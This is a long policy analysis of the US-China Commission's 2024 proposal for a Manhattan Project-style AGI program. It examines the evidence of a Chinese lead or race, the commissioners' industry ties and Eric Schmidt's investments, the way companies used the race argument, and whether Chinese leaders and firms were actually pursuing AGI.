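| Advanced chips | Chinese firms about five years behind world leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Cloud computing | Three American companies had 67 percent of the world market; the three largest Chinese ones had about 8 percent |
| AI models | Chinese companies at least one year behind by one estimate, at least two by another |
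| Top 2 percent of AI researchers | 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China, as of 2022 |
| Data | Each country had some advantages |

The estimates for models were informed opinions rather than measurements. The first came from more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers who spoke to the *New York Times* in February 2024. Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the second two months later. The commissioners also cited analysts who thought by June 2024 that two Chinese models had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so that comparison also suggests a gap of a little over a year.

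The best evidence for urgency came from trends. The share of top researchers working in China had at least quadrupled in three years, from less than 3 percent in 2019. The Chinese government was also investing heavily in chips, including through a new $47.5 billion fund. But the commissioners thought China was unlikely to catch up in making high-end AI chips at scale with current technology, because its factories depended on Western equipment and too many of the advanced chips they made were faulty.

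A country that is ahead can still have good reason to hurry, but the commissioners didn't argue in the chapter that America should use its lead while it had one. To make that argument, they would have needed to explain why the companies that had produced the lead were likely to lose it without a crash program.

The chapter's pages on military AI don't show a need for AGI either. The commissioners cited a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to involve AI directly. Autonomous vehicles made up 38 percent of those, intelligence and surveillance systems 17 percent, and command and control 4 percent. The commissioners warned that the figures were old and incomplete. China's armed forces clearly wanted AI, which supports treating China as a military rival. But self-steering drones and software that sorts satellite images don't need AGI, and the United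 States could respond to them without it.

The chapter also contained a warning that the commissioners didn't apply to their own proposal. In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", and two months later the government issued its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If a Go match could help prompt a national program, an American announcement of a Manhattan Project for AGI might well prompt a larger one.

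### Where the idea came from

The chapter drew on a commission hearing on February 1, 2024, which Helberg co-chaired. In his opening statement, printed in the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), he called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could "solve any puzzle". This is close to AGI, though he didn't use the term.

Helberg also argued that a tie with China would be a defeat. He said China has about four times America's population, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, it could have four times the economic output and "maybe four times our military". He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that America should aim for dominance. The arithmetic is right, but it concerns productivity across the whole economy. A country could match America's best AI models and stay far poorer if most of its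 companies used them badly. In the chapter, the commissioners cited a study that found China was struggling to adopt AI innovations at scale.

The witness on military AI was Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, and his testimony was much calmer. He told the commissioners that there was little public information about the Chinese military actually using AI systems at scale, and that its drones still relied heavily on human operators. He listed reasons why China might fall short, including corruption, a lack of trained people and the Communist Party's need for control. He thought most of the changes from AI would be narrow and gradual for some years, although later ones could be revolutionary. His five recommendations were:

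- constrain China's military and repressive uses of AI, but narrowly enough to avoid self-defeating steps
- build American military AI, with thorough testing
- keep shaping international rules
- talk to China about the risks of military AI
- gather more intelligence on what China could do

None of these is a race to AGI. Of the other witnesses, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND, a research organization, discussed AI-written propaganda, and a colleague covered quantum technology. Ngor Luong of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind it and the rules governing it. The commissioners used the testimony of all three for those subjects in their chapter.

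Kuiken wasn't yet on the commission in February. The transcript from that month lists seven commissioners, and the November report lists those seven plus five more, including Kuiken. He told Axios what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table", so by his own account he proposed it. This is the only direct evidence of where the recommendation came from. The commissioners have not published a draft or minutes that would show how his idea became the final text.

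Many people who follow AI suspected another source. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long series of essays in which he predicted AGI within a few years, expected the government to take charge of building it, and compared that effort to the Manhattan Project. The timing fits, since the commissioners' report covers events up to October 11, and the resemblance is fairly strong. But the commissioners don't mention Aschenbrenner in their discussion of AI, and Kuiken didn't credit him in the Axios interview, so his influence is only a reasonable guess. Helberg, at least, was already calling for technological dominance four months before the essays came out.

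If the commissioners borrowed from Aschenbrenner, they left out much of his argument. Their recommendation does not address protecting AI laboratories from Chinese spies or controlling systems smarter than people, though he gave whole chapters to each.

The evidence that companies influenced the proposal is even weaker. Tong pointed out that OpenAI had published a blueprint for American AI strategy the week before, and had also called for more government funding. The company and the commission wanted similar things at the same time, but that doesn't show they had talked. In the letter accompanying their report, the commissioners described official trips to Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands, and briefings on topics such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese surveillance. They mentioned no visit to an AI company, though they didn't claim that the list of briefings was complete.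 Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. This tied him to the industry but isn't evidence about who suggested the proposal.

### How the commissioners voted

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report and send it to Congress. They also voted on which of their 32 recommendations were especially important (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*). Neither the report nor the statement includes a separate vote count for the AGI proposal.

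The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how strongly each member felt about AGI. A commissioner who cared mostly about Taiwan or toys with toxic paint could have had doubts about the first recommendation and still voted for a report that contained 31 other recommendations. The commissioners never said that they had ranked the ten key recommendations. Many news reports, including those in The Washington Times and MeriTalk, called AGI the "top" recommendation. It was listed first, but it may or may not have been the most important one to the commissioners.

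Cleveland's speech at the release gives some reason for doubt. She talked at length about Chinese exports and unsafe consumer goods. On technology, she named AI as one of four fields in which China was speeding up, and said the recommendations addressed export controls, technology imports, investment reviews and coordination with partners. She didn't mention AGI or a Manhattan Project. She did leave security matters to the vice chair, Reva Price, but the chairman's omission is still surprising, because the report's first recommendation was a race to build superhuman AI.

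### How the commissioners defended it

Helberg defended the proposal to Reuters by saying that countries which are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". The historical claim is reasonable, but it concerns exploiting a technology rather than inventing it, so it supports getting AI into factories and armies quickly at least as well as it supports racing to build AGI. The commissioners' report gave no evidence for the claim about China, though it may be true.

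Kuiken went further at the report's release. He said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would find itself "at a perpetual strategic disadvantage", The Washington Times reported. That is about the strongest form of the claim that victory would be lasting and decisive. The commissioners were more careful in the report chapter, where they wrote that a lead in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, would tip the balance of power and bring economic benefits "far into the 21st century". That would be a large advantage, but it leaves room for the other side to recover.

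The chapter itself includes an example of a recovery. In 2019 the American government cut off the Chinese company Huawei from many chips and from the licensed version of Android, the software that ran its phones. Technology publications expected the damage to be permanent. The commissioners wrote that five years later Huawei was still competitive in phones, and more than 900 million devices used its own operating system. AGI might be different because it could speed up the research that leads to better AGI, but the commissioners needed to argue this and didn't.

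In the Axios interview, Kuiken said that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which he described as contracts with industry to build an atomic bomb and put a man on the moon.

The comparison suggests that Kuiken wanted the government to pay companies to develop AGI, not to move their scientists to a secret site like Los Alamos. But companies worked on the Manhattan Project and Apollo under a government body with a budget and overall responsibility, the Army for the first and NASA for the second. The engineers also knew what success would look like, whether a bomb that exploded or an astronaut on the moon. The USCC's proposal had nothing comparable, and in 2021 the NSCAI had already rejected the moon race as a model for AI.

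Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered that most people would rather the American government had it, and that "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His answer addressed which government should own AGI, but didn't address whether any government could control it. He then conceded that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". Schriver, asked about regulation, said the lack of it didn't concern him at that point, and that he would worry more if America were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

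Asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had startled American investors and officials the month before, Kuiken said he had told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and that they shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This helps explain why the commissioners recommended a race without showing that China was in one. By his reasoning, they didn't need to know whether it was, because a warning might come too late and starting early was safer.

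This argument has some merit, because China is secretive and DeepSeek had surprised people who followed the subject professionally. But the same reasoning would justify a crash program in any technology where a rival might be hiding its progress, and no evidence from China could count against it. It also ignores the risk that America would start a race China had not been running. A year earlier, Stokes had suggested a less expensive response to the same uncertainty, telling the commissioners to make it a priority to find out what China was actually doing.

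## Who wrote the reports, and did they stand to gain?

Several NSCAI members stood to gain. Four of the 15 were executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all sell cloud computing to the government, and Eric Schmidt, the chair, invested in AI companies while he led the commission. The USCC had weaker ties to the industry. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, but the AGI proposal came from Michael Kuiken, a longtime Senate aide. There is good evidence that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China when it suited them, but much less evidence that this is why either commission adopted it.

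### The NSCAI's members

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. He had no role there by the time of the final report, but Northrop (2022), in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile for The Wire China, reported that he still owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet, roughly a quarter of his estimated $20 billion fortune. After a cyberattack on Google in 2009, Schmidt argued that the company should stay in China, and lost the argument. By Northrop's account, he became a hawk between 2018 and 2021, the years in which he joined and led the commission.

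Robert Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense until 2017. In that job he set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video and had Google as a contractor for a time. He then joined the board of Raytheon, a weapons maker.

The four executives were Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon Web Services and had just been named Amazon's next chief executive; Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business. Their companies were rivals and government suppliers. While the commission was working, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were fighting over a single Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

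According to EPIC, the privacy group that sued the commission, the other nine members as of December 2019 included a venture capitalist, the head of In-Q-Tel (which invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies), a university president, an AI researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Jason Matheny, who directed CSET.

### The USCC's members

Helberg had worked on policy at Google before he became an adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. He also cofounded the Hill & Valley Forum, a yearly meeting of technology executives and lawmakers. According to AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), it first met in March 2023 to combat China's influence on the American technology industry. So he held his views on China well before the AGI proposal, and he had a professional interest in them too. (He later took a senior post in the State Department.)

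Kuiken had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and had earlier worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee. By 2024 he was a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. Randall Schriver, who defended the proposal alongside him, had been the Pentagon's senior official for Asia in Donald Trump's first term and chaired the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank on Asian security.

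None of the three was an AI researcher, and the report would have benefited from one. In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". The errors are small, but the report proposed a national program to build superhuman AI. Horvitz or Moore would have caught these mistakes, which is a decent argument for having people from the companies on such commissions.

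### Schmidt's investments

In an October 2022 article that Newsio reposted, CNBC's Eamon Javers reported that Schmidt had invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight, five months after his appointment to the commission. It was the first of a handful of direct investments he made in AI companies. Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 such investments while he was chair, counting those by venture funds that he or his family foundation partly financed.

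Javers found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule. People close to Schmidt said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a confidential filing, and his spokesperson said he had complied with all the rules. Walter Shaub, a former head of the Office of Government Ethics, called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest", though technically legal. He said Schmidt could have published his holdings or stopped investing in AI until the commission finished.

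Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, took up the matter in a December 2022 letter to the defense secretary (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). The letter relied on Javers and on an investigation by the technology news site Protocol. Protocol had found that Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture capital firm, backed companies that won federal contracts, some of them while he was chair. The companies included Duality Technologies, which did work for the Pentagon's research agency, and Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force chose for contracts worth up to $950 million. The Air Force set the same ceiling for dozens of companies and promised none of them the full amount.

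The start-ups probably mattered less to Schmidt's wealth than his Alphabet shares, which were well known. The NSCAI's recommendations would hardly have affected a freight software company, whereas Google could expect to sell more cloud computing if the government spent more on AI. Northrop, who reported both admiration for Schmidt and suspicion of him, wrote that there was no evidence that Google got preferential treatment in contracts because of him.

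*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024), by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reported that Schmidt's foundation put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings. Two years later, in their final report, the NSCAI commissioners called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and used it as an example of the competition the West faced. The watchdog group treats this as hypocrisy, and it may be. But the investment also weakens the theory that Schmidt exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit, since a sharp break with China would have put that money at risk.

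The same group found a more specific problem in the commission's emails. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private venture, asked the commission's staff to suggest people in Chinese AI for Schmidt to meet "in a personal capacity". The research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Federal rules bar officials in Schmidt's category from asking subordinates to do personal work on government time. The emails don't show what the staff did, or that anyone gained by it, but this looks closer to a breach than any of the investments do.

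### The lawsuit over secrecy

The Tech Transparency Project got those emails through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public the right to request documents from federal agencies. The government had argued that the act didn't apply to the commission.

In its first year, the commission held dozens of meetings and heard more than 100 briefings, all in private. EPIC asked the Pentagon for records in February 2019 and the commission in September, then sued the Pentagon, the commission and Schmidt. The judge, Trevor McFadden, refused an emergency order in October. On December 3 he rejected the government's position, which required him not to read the act literally. According to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019), he compared this invitation to "a stranger offering candy to a child". He ruled that the commission was an agency and had to release its documents.

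McFadden's second ruling, *EPIC v. AI Commission* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), concerned the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That law requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their records without waiting for a request. The government argued that one body could not be subject to both this law and the Freedom of Information Act. McFadden disagreed, because the Freedom of Information Act covers documents that already exist, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act governs a body's future work. From June 2020 the commission had to obey both. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the two sides settled in July 2021, four months after the final report.

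The commission had released records in 14 batches by the end of February 2021. They included:

- an internal paper on Chinese surveillance, which called its consequences "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI
- emails about a footnote that sharply criticized the European Union's main privacy law
- an outside presentation in favor of AI tools for screening job applicants, and of badges that track how much employees talk to one another
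- emails from Schmidt, Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore
- proof that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics form

The footnote matters most for the question of interests, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were all subject to the European law and had commercial reasons to dislike it. But the commission blacked out the names in that exchange, so the emails don't show whether any of the four executives took part. EPIC's summaries of the 14 batches don't describe any message in which a company dictated a recommendation. The lawsuit showed that the commissioners had preferred to work in secret and made them stop, but it didn't uncover a scandal.

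### How companies used the race

Some researchers make a broader argument that hardly depends on commissioners' personal finances. They say technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that officials in Washington came to take the idea for granted.

The fullest version is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, Coleman Snell, and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. They traced what companies and investors had said about China since 2017, in advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress, and compared it with what those companies wanted from the government at the time. Examples like these can show that companies used the argument, but not how often it changed an official's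 mind.

According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Seven years after Altman's warning, the USCC proposed an American project under nearly the same name. In 2025, OpenAI submitted comments for the White House's AI plan that mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to it, including a request for looser copyright rules for training data.

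The AI Now Institute made a similar case in 2023, using lobbying papers and public statements on competition law, privacy and public funding. Its best evidence is a photograph of the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a congressional hearing in 2018. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Twelve former security officials signed a letter in 2021 warning that new competition laws would hurt America in its contest with China. Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.

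Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen said policymakers who favor regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. Hashim told the same magazine that "very experienced lobbyists" talk about China a lot because it works.

Together, these examples are convincing evidence that companies used the race to get what they wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a reason to expect exaggeration: the companies know more about the technology than the officials they lobby, and they gain from policies that treat it as a contest. But most of the examples date from after the NSCAI's final report, when officials had already been hearing about the race from their own advisers for years.

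The order of events is a problem for *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) too. It examines the themes of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, and finds that company witnesses linked American values to unrestricted AI development and that senators then made the same link. The senators may have learned it from the witnesses, but the NSCAI commissioners had told Congress in 2021 that the contest with China was about values, so the witnesses may instead have been telling senators what they already believed.

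The companies also disagreed about how to win the race. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports because China might otherwise pull ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America would win by sharing its technology with the world. Lobbyists can use the idea of a race to support nearly any policy, which helps explain why the idea spread but also makes it harder to treat "the industry" as having a single plan.

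Bias can have sources other than money, and the critics have ties of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also funded CSET and RAND, two research groups that the article credits with shaping Joe Biden's China policy. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford before he directed CSET. If something other than the evidence influenced his vote on the NSCAI, it was more likely worry about catastrophe than about Alphabet's stock price.

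### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the commissions say that most of the people who understand AI best work for companies. This is largely true, and Congress chose members on that basis. Mac Thornberry, the Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt, a well-known donor to Barack Obama. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that people paid attention to the NSCAI's report partly "because of who wrote it". But Congress could have had the same expertise with fewer conflicts of interest if it had called Jassy and Catz as witnesses and given their votes to academics, or required every member to publish their investments.

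The second defense is that both commissions were bipartisan. Bipartisanship protects against bias toward a party but does little about bias toward an industry, because large companies cultivate both parties, and both parties took part in the appointments that put four of these companies' executives on the NSCAI.

The agreement of members without business interests is better evidence. Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Ken Ford, who ran a research institute in Florida, knew the field well enough to object if Schmidt or Jassy had made unfounded claims, and both joined the consensus. They weren't entirely disinterested, since almost any laboratory in the country would have welcomed $32 billion a year for research, but neither was selling cloud computing to the Pentagon.

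A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to gain. Where the NSCAI commissioners gave evidence that readers can check, such as America's falling share of chip manufacturing, their finances make no difference. Interests matter more when readers have to rely on the writer's judgment. The clearest case is the article Schmidt co-wrote, which the commissioners cited in their draft when they called China a peer. Readers of that article can reasonably care that he had billions of dollars in an AI company.

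### Who would have gained from the recommendations

If the commissioners had been writing mainly for their own companies, their recommendations would tend to benefit those companies, and some do.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on commissioners' companies |
|---|---|
| NSCAI: more federal money for AI research | Gain, because much of the computing would run on their clouds |
| NSCAI: at least $8 billion a year for AI at the Pentagon | Gain, also for start-ups that Schmidt had backed |
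| NSCAI: easier visas for skilled workers | Gain, shared with universities and smaller rivals |
| NSCAI: subsidies for American chip factories | Small gain as buyers of chips; the money would go to chipmakers |
| NSCAI: export controls on chipmaking equipment | Little direct effect; equipment makers would lose sales |
| NSCAI: an academy and a reserve for government technologists | Small loss, from competition for the same people |
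| NSCAI: risk assessments and independent audits of federal AI | Small loss, from extra work for anyone selling AI to agencies |
| USCC: multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies | Uncertain for Palantir; large gain for the companies that build the biggest models |
| USCC: top priority rating for AI supplies | Gain for whoever held the rated orders |

The research money is the least obvious gain, since it sounds like help for universities. The NSCAI commissioners argued for distributing it widely. They warned that a few large companies were beginning to dominate AI and leaving start-ups with "narrowing paths to growth", an argument that went against those companies' interests. But when the government began planning a shared computing resource for researchers, citing the NSCAI's report, the AI Now Institute objected that the government would have to rent the computing from the same few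 companies.

Schmidt may also have had more to gain from the chip subsidies than the executives did. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that the 2022 chip law, which he and his associates helped shape, could benefit his network of investments.

The commissioners' omissions may have benefited the industry as much as their recommendations did. EPIC had urged them to propose binding limits on AI for Congress to enact, and complains that they didn't, though it credits them with recommending audits, privacy reviews and a task force to suggest legal limits. The omission would have pleased Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but also the Pentagon, which wanted to use AI freely, so it doesn't show whose interests prevailed.

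The USCC is harder to reconcile with the view that company insiders wrote the race into policy. In its first recommendation, it asked for contracts for AI companies more openly than the NSCAI did in any of its main requests. The obvious beneficiaries would have been OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, none of which had an executive on the commission. Palantir, the company with the clearest link to a commissioner, mostly sells software that puts other companies' models to use. It might have gained work helping the government manage a great deal of AI, or the money might have gone to bigger competitors. Kuiken, who proposed the program, had made his career in the Senate.

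## Was China racing to build AGI?

The Chinese government probably wasn't racing to build AGI in November 2024, when the USCC proposed that America should. Its policies in 2026 still favored chips, robots and the spread of AI through the economy. Several Chinese companies did want to build AGI, and at least one founder had said so before the USCC's report. But they mostly seem to have expected to follow American companies closely rather than get there first. American export controls clearly pushed China toward making its own chips, but it is much harder to tell whether American talk of a race has pushed it toward AGI.

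### The 2017 plan

Americans who believe China wants to dominate AI usually begin by citing the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. In the translation Garrison Lovely quoted in Obsolete, the plan aimed for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center".

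*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the German research institute MERICS, translates the same goal differently, as becoming a "major AI innovation center in the world". The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no "a" or "the" to show which is meant. The world can have several major centers but only one primary one, so part of the argument over China's ambitions depends on how the word is translated.

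Even the stronger translation describes leadership rather than dominance. The NSCAI commissioners had set the same goal for America, and few Americans would consider that a plan to rule the world.

Lovely also considered the State Council's 2030 target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion by his conversion. A market research firm was forecasting that China's AI market would reach $155 billion that year anyway, compared with $224 billion for the American market. He concluded that the target showed ordinary industrial ambition, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double an economy's output per person every year. But the trillion yuan covered only the core AI industry, and he left out the State Council's target for related industries, which was ten times as large. The full target was very ambitious for an industrial policy, but still far below what an economist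 would predict for a country with superhuman AI.

The plan does support the claim that China is a rival. Chinese leaders have described AI as a historic chance to leapfrog the United States economically and militarily, according to MERICS. They could have that ambition without having AGI in mind.

### The case that China was not racing

Lovely responded the same day to Helberg's claim that China was racing toward AGI. He did not claim that China wasn't racing, but argued that if the commissioners had solid evidence, they would have included it in the report. He also mentioned some signs of caution in China. Xi Jinping had just called for more dialogue on AI at a meeting with Joe Biden in Peru. In July 2024, the Communist Party had issued a document that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered the clearest indication so far that worries about AI safety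 had reached the top leadership. Lovely advised readers to take such statements "with a grain of salt".

This was a good criticism of the report but weaker evidence of China's intentions. A plan from 2017 and some diplomatic remarks can't show what Chinese leaders privately wanted two years after ChatGPT's release. The commissioners may also have had classified evidence they couldn't publish, though they could have told readers it existed. But Kuiken's later defense, that China might surprise everyone, suggests he hadn't seen Chinese plans to build AGI.

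The pseudonymous writer Gwern added a long comment, which Lovely reprinted, relaying the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist who had predicted for years that China would overtake the West in science. Hsu had recently met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. By Gwern's account, he had found "no interest or investment in an AI arms race". The top of the government was more concerned with chips, Taiwan and an aging population. Nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on training one model without explicit backing from the top, and people were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years later and make most of the money. These are one traveler's secondhand impressions, but they deserve some weight because they went against what Hsu usually said.

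Gwern then asked what America would do if it raced alone and won. Gwern argued that showing AGI was possible would give Xi an excellent reason to declare an emergency and start racing, perhaps a year behind. The USCC's commissioners did not answer this question in their report.

The fullest academic argument that China was not racing is "The Most Dangerous Fiction", by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who also studied how American companies promoted the race. It was in circulation by 2025 and appeared as a book chapter in 2026. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He still thinks the stakes are real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as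 saying it is plausible that a leader in AI could at some point make its advantage permanent.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave their reasons in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and thought current methods were a promising step toward it but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. There was no sign of large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

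Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee much the same in April 2026. "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI", he said in testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He said the government wanted to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, while companies concentrated on making models cheap to run. This was partly out of necessity. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI.

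China may have spent less because its leaders didn't believe in AGI. Its companies may also have been unable to buy enough chips, even if its leaders wanted AGI. Chan's evidence about policy goals is therefore more useful than his spending figures for judging what Chinese leaders wanted. The spending figures are better evidence of how likely they were to get it.

### What Chinese companies wanted

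The best evidence for Helberg's claim concerns companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that his company's goal was AGI. The USCC's commissioners could have quoted him but did not. He was still committed to that goal in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting. Thompson (2026) describes the transcript in *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews with a dozen specialists.

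DeepSeek was not the only Chinese company pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, as Amadori and colleagues note. Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, lists AGI and expansion abroad as its goals. By November 2026, company leaders were also openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu, another leading developer, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies had come to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

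Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking Chinese companies were more serious about AGI than most people believed. He added that the companies saw themselves as fast followers that could build on the hard work they expected American laboratories to do on alignment and security. This fits what Hsu had heard in 2024.

A company can sincerely aim for AGI without racing to be first. It may even prefer to be second, since the leader pays for the failed experiments. The difference matters for the USCC's proposal because a follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. If Chinese companies were mainly following, an American crash program would have given them advances to follow sooner.

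Founders' statements are limited evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Saying "we are building AGI" helps a founder attract investors and young researchers, in Hangzhou as in San Francisco. A founder's aim also isn't the government's aim, even in China, where the state has far more power over companies than in America. A national race would require Xi or his colleagues to adopt the goal and direct money and chips to it.

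### What the Chinese state paid for

The Chinese government has spent heavily on AI, but MERICS found that direct state support went mainly to chips, with much less going to developers of models and applications. The national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase, which began in 2014, 204 billion in its second, and 340 billion in its third, announced in 2024, for a total of about $95 billion. Local governments offered model developers vouchers that covered 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs. Shenzhen, the most generous city, capped its vouchers at 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year for all companies together, which is less than Microsoft spent on AI every eight hours in 2025.

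Other funding commitments are larger but less specific. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan in financing over five years for the AI industry and its suppliers. According to Chan, the government also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, with robots and other "embodied AI" among its key targets. Neither is an AGI program, although some of the money could help a company that wanted to build AGI.

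Some local policies have AGI in their titles. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. A month earlier the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, had told officials to give it more attention. The term literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and Chinese writers also use it for chatbots that already exist. For example, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, write of breakthroughs in *tongyong rengong zhineng* technology "represented by large language models". If the term is always translated as "AGI", American readers could easily see a national AGI policy and the start of a race, whereas "general-purpose AI" would suggest a policy to help companies catch up with ChatGPT.

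Some Chinese scientists certainly mean the ambitious version of AGI. Zhu Songchun directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory that opened in 2020. In March 2023 he proposed that China treat AGI as it once treated "two bombs, one satellite", the program that gave it nuclear weapons and a space rocket. He was calling for something like a Manhattan Project 20 months before the USCC called for an American one. His proposal is better evidence for Helberg's claim than anything in the USCC's report. However, Zhu was one member of a very large advisory body, and the leadership didn't publicly take up the proposal.

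The researcher Zilan Qian, whose work Thompson quotes, found that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to come from machines that interact with the physical world, not from a sudden burst of self-improvement in software. If they are right, a subsidy for humanoid robots also funds work toward AGI, and Chan's distinction between adoption and AGI is too sharp. But the government would have strong reasons to want robots anyway, because China has a huge manufacturing sector and a shrinking workforce.

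Chinese companies' openness should also count as evidence against a race to AGI. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were all releasing their strongest models for anyone to download, as the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) proudly described. A government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power, and that its companies were close to it, would be very unlikely to let them give their work to the Americans. The Chinese government might still have hidden an AGI project, at least for a while, as the American government hid the Manhattan Project.

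### Chinese warnings about losing control

In September 2026, after researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that AI could escape human control, Chinese officials dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), they saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Her earlier column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), suggested that the government's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

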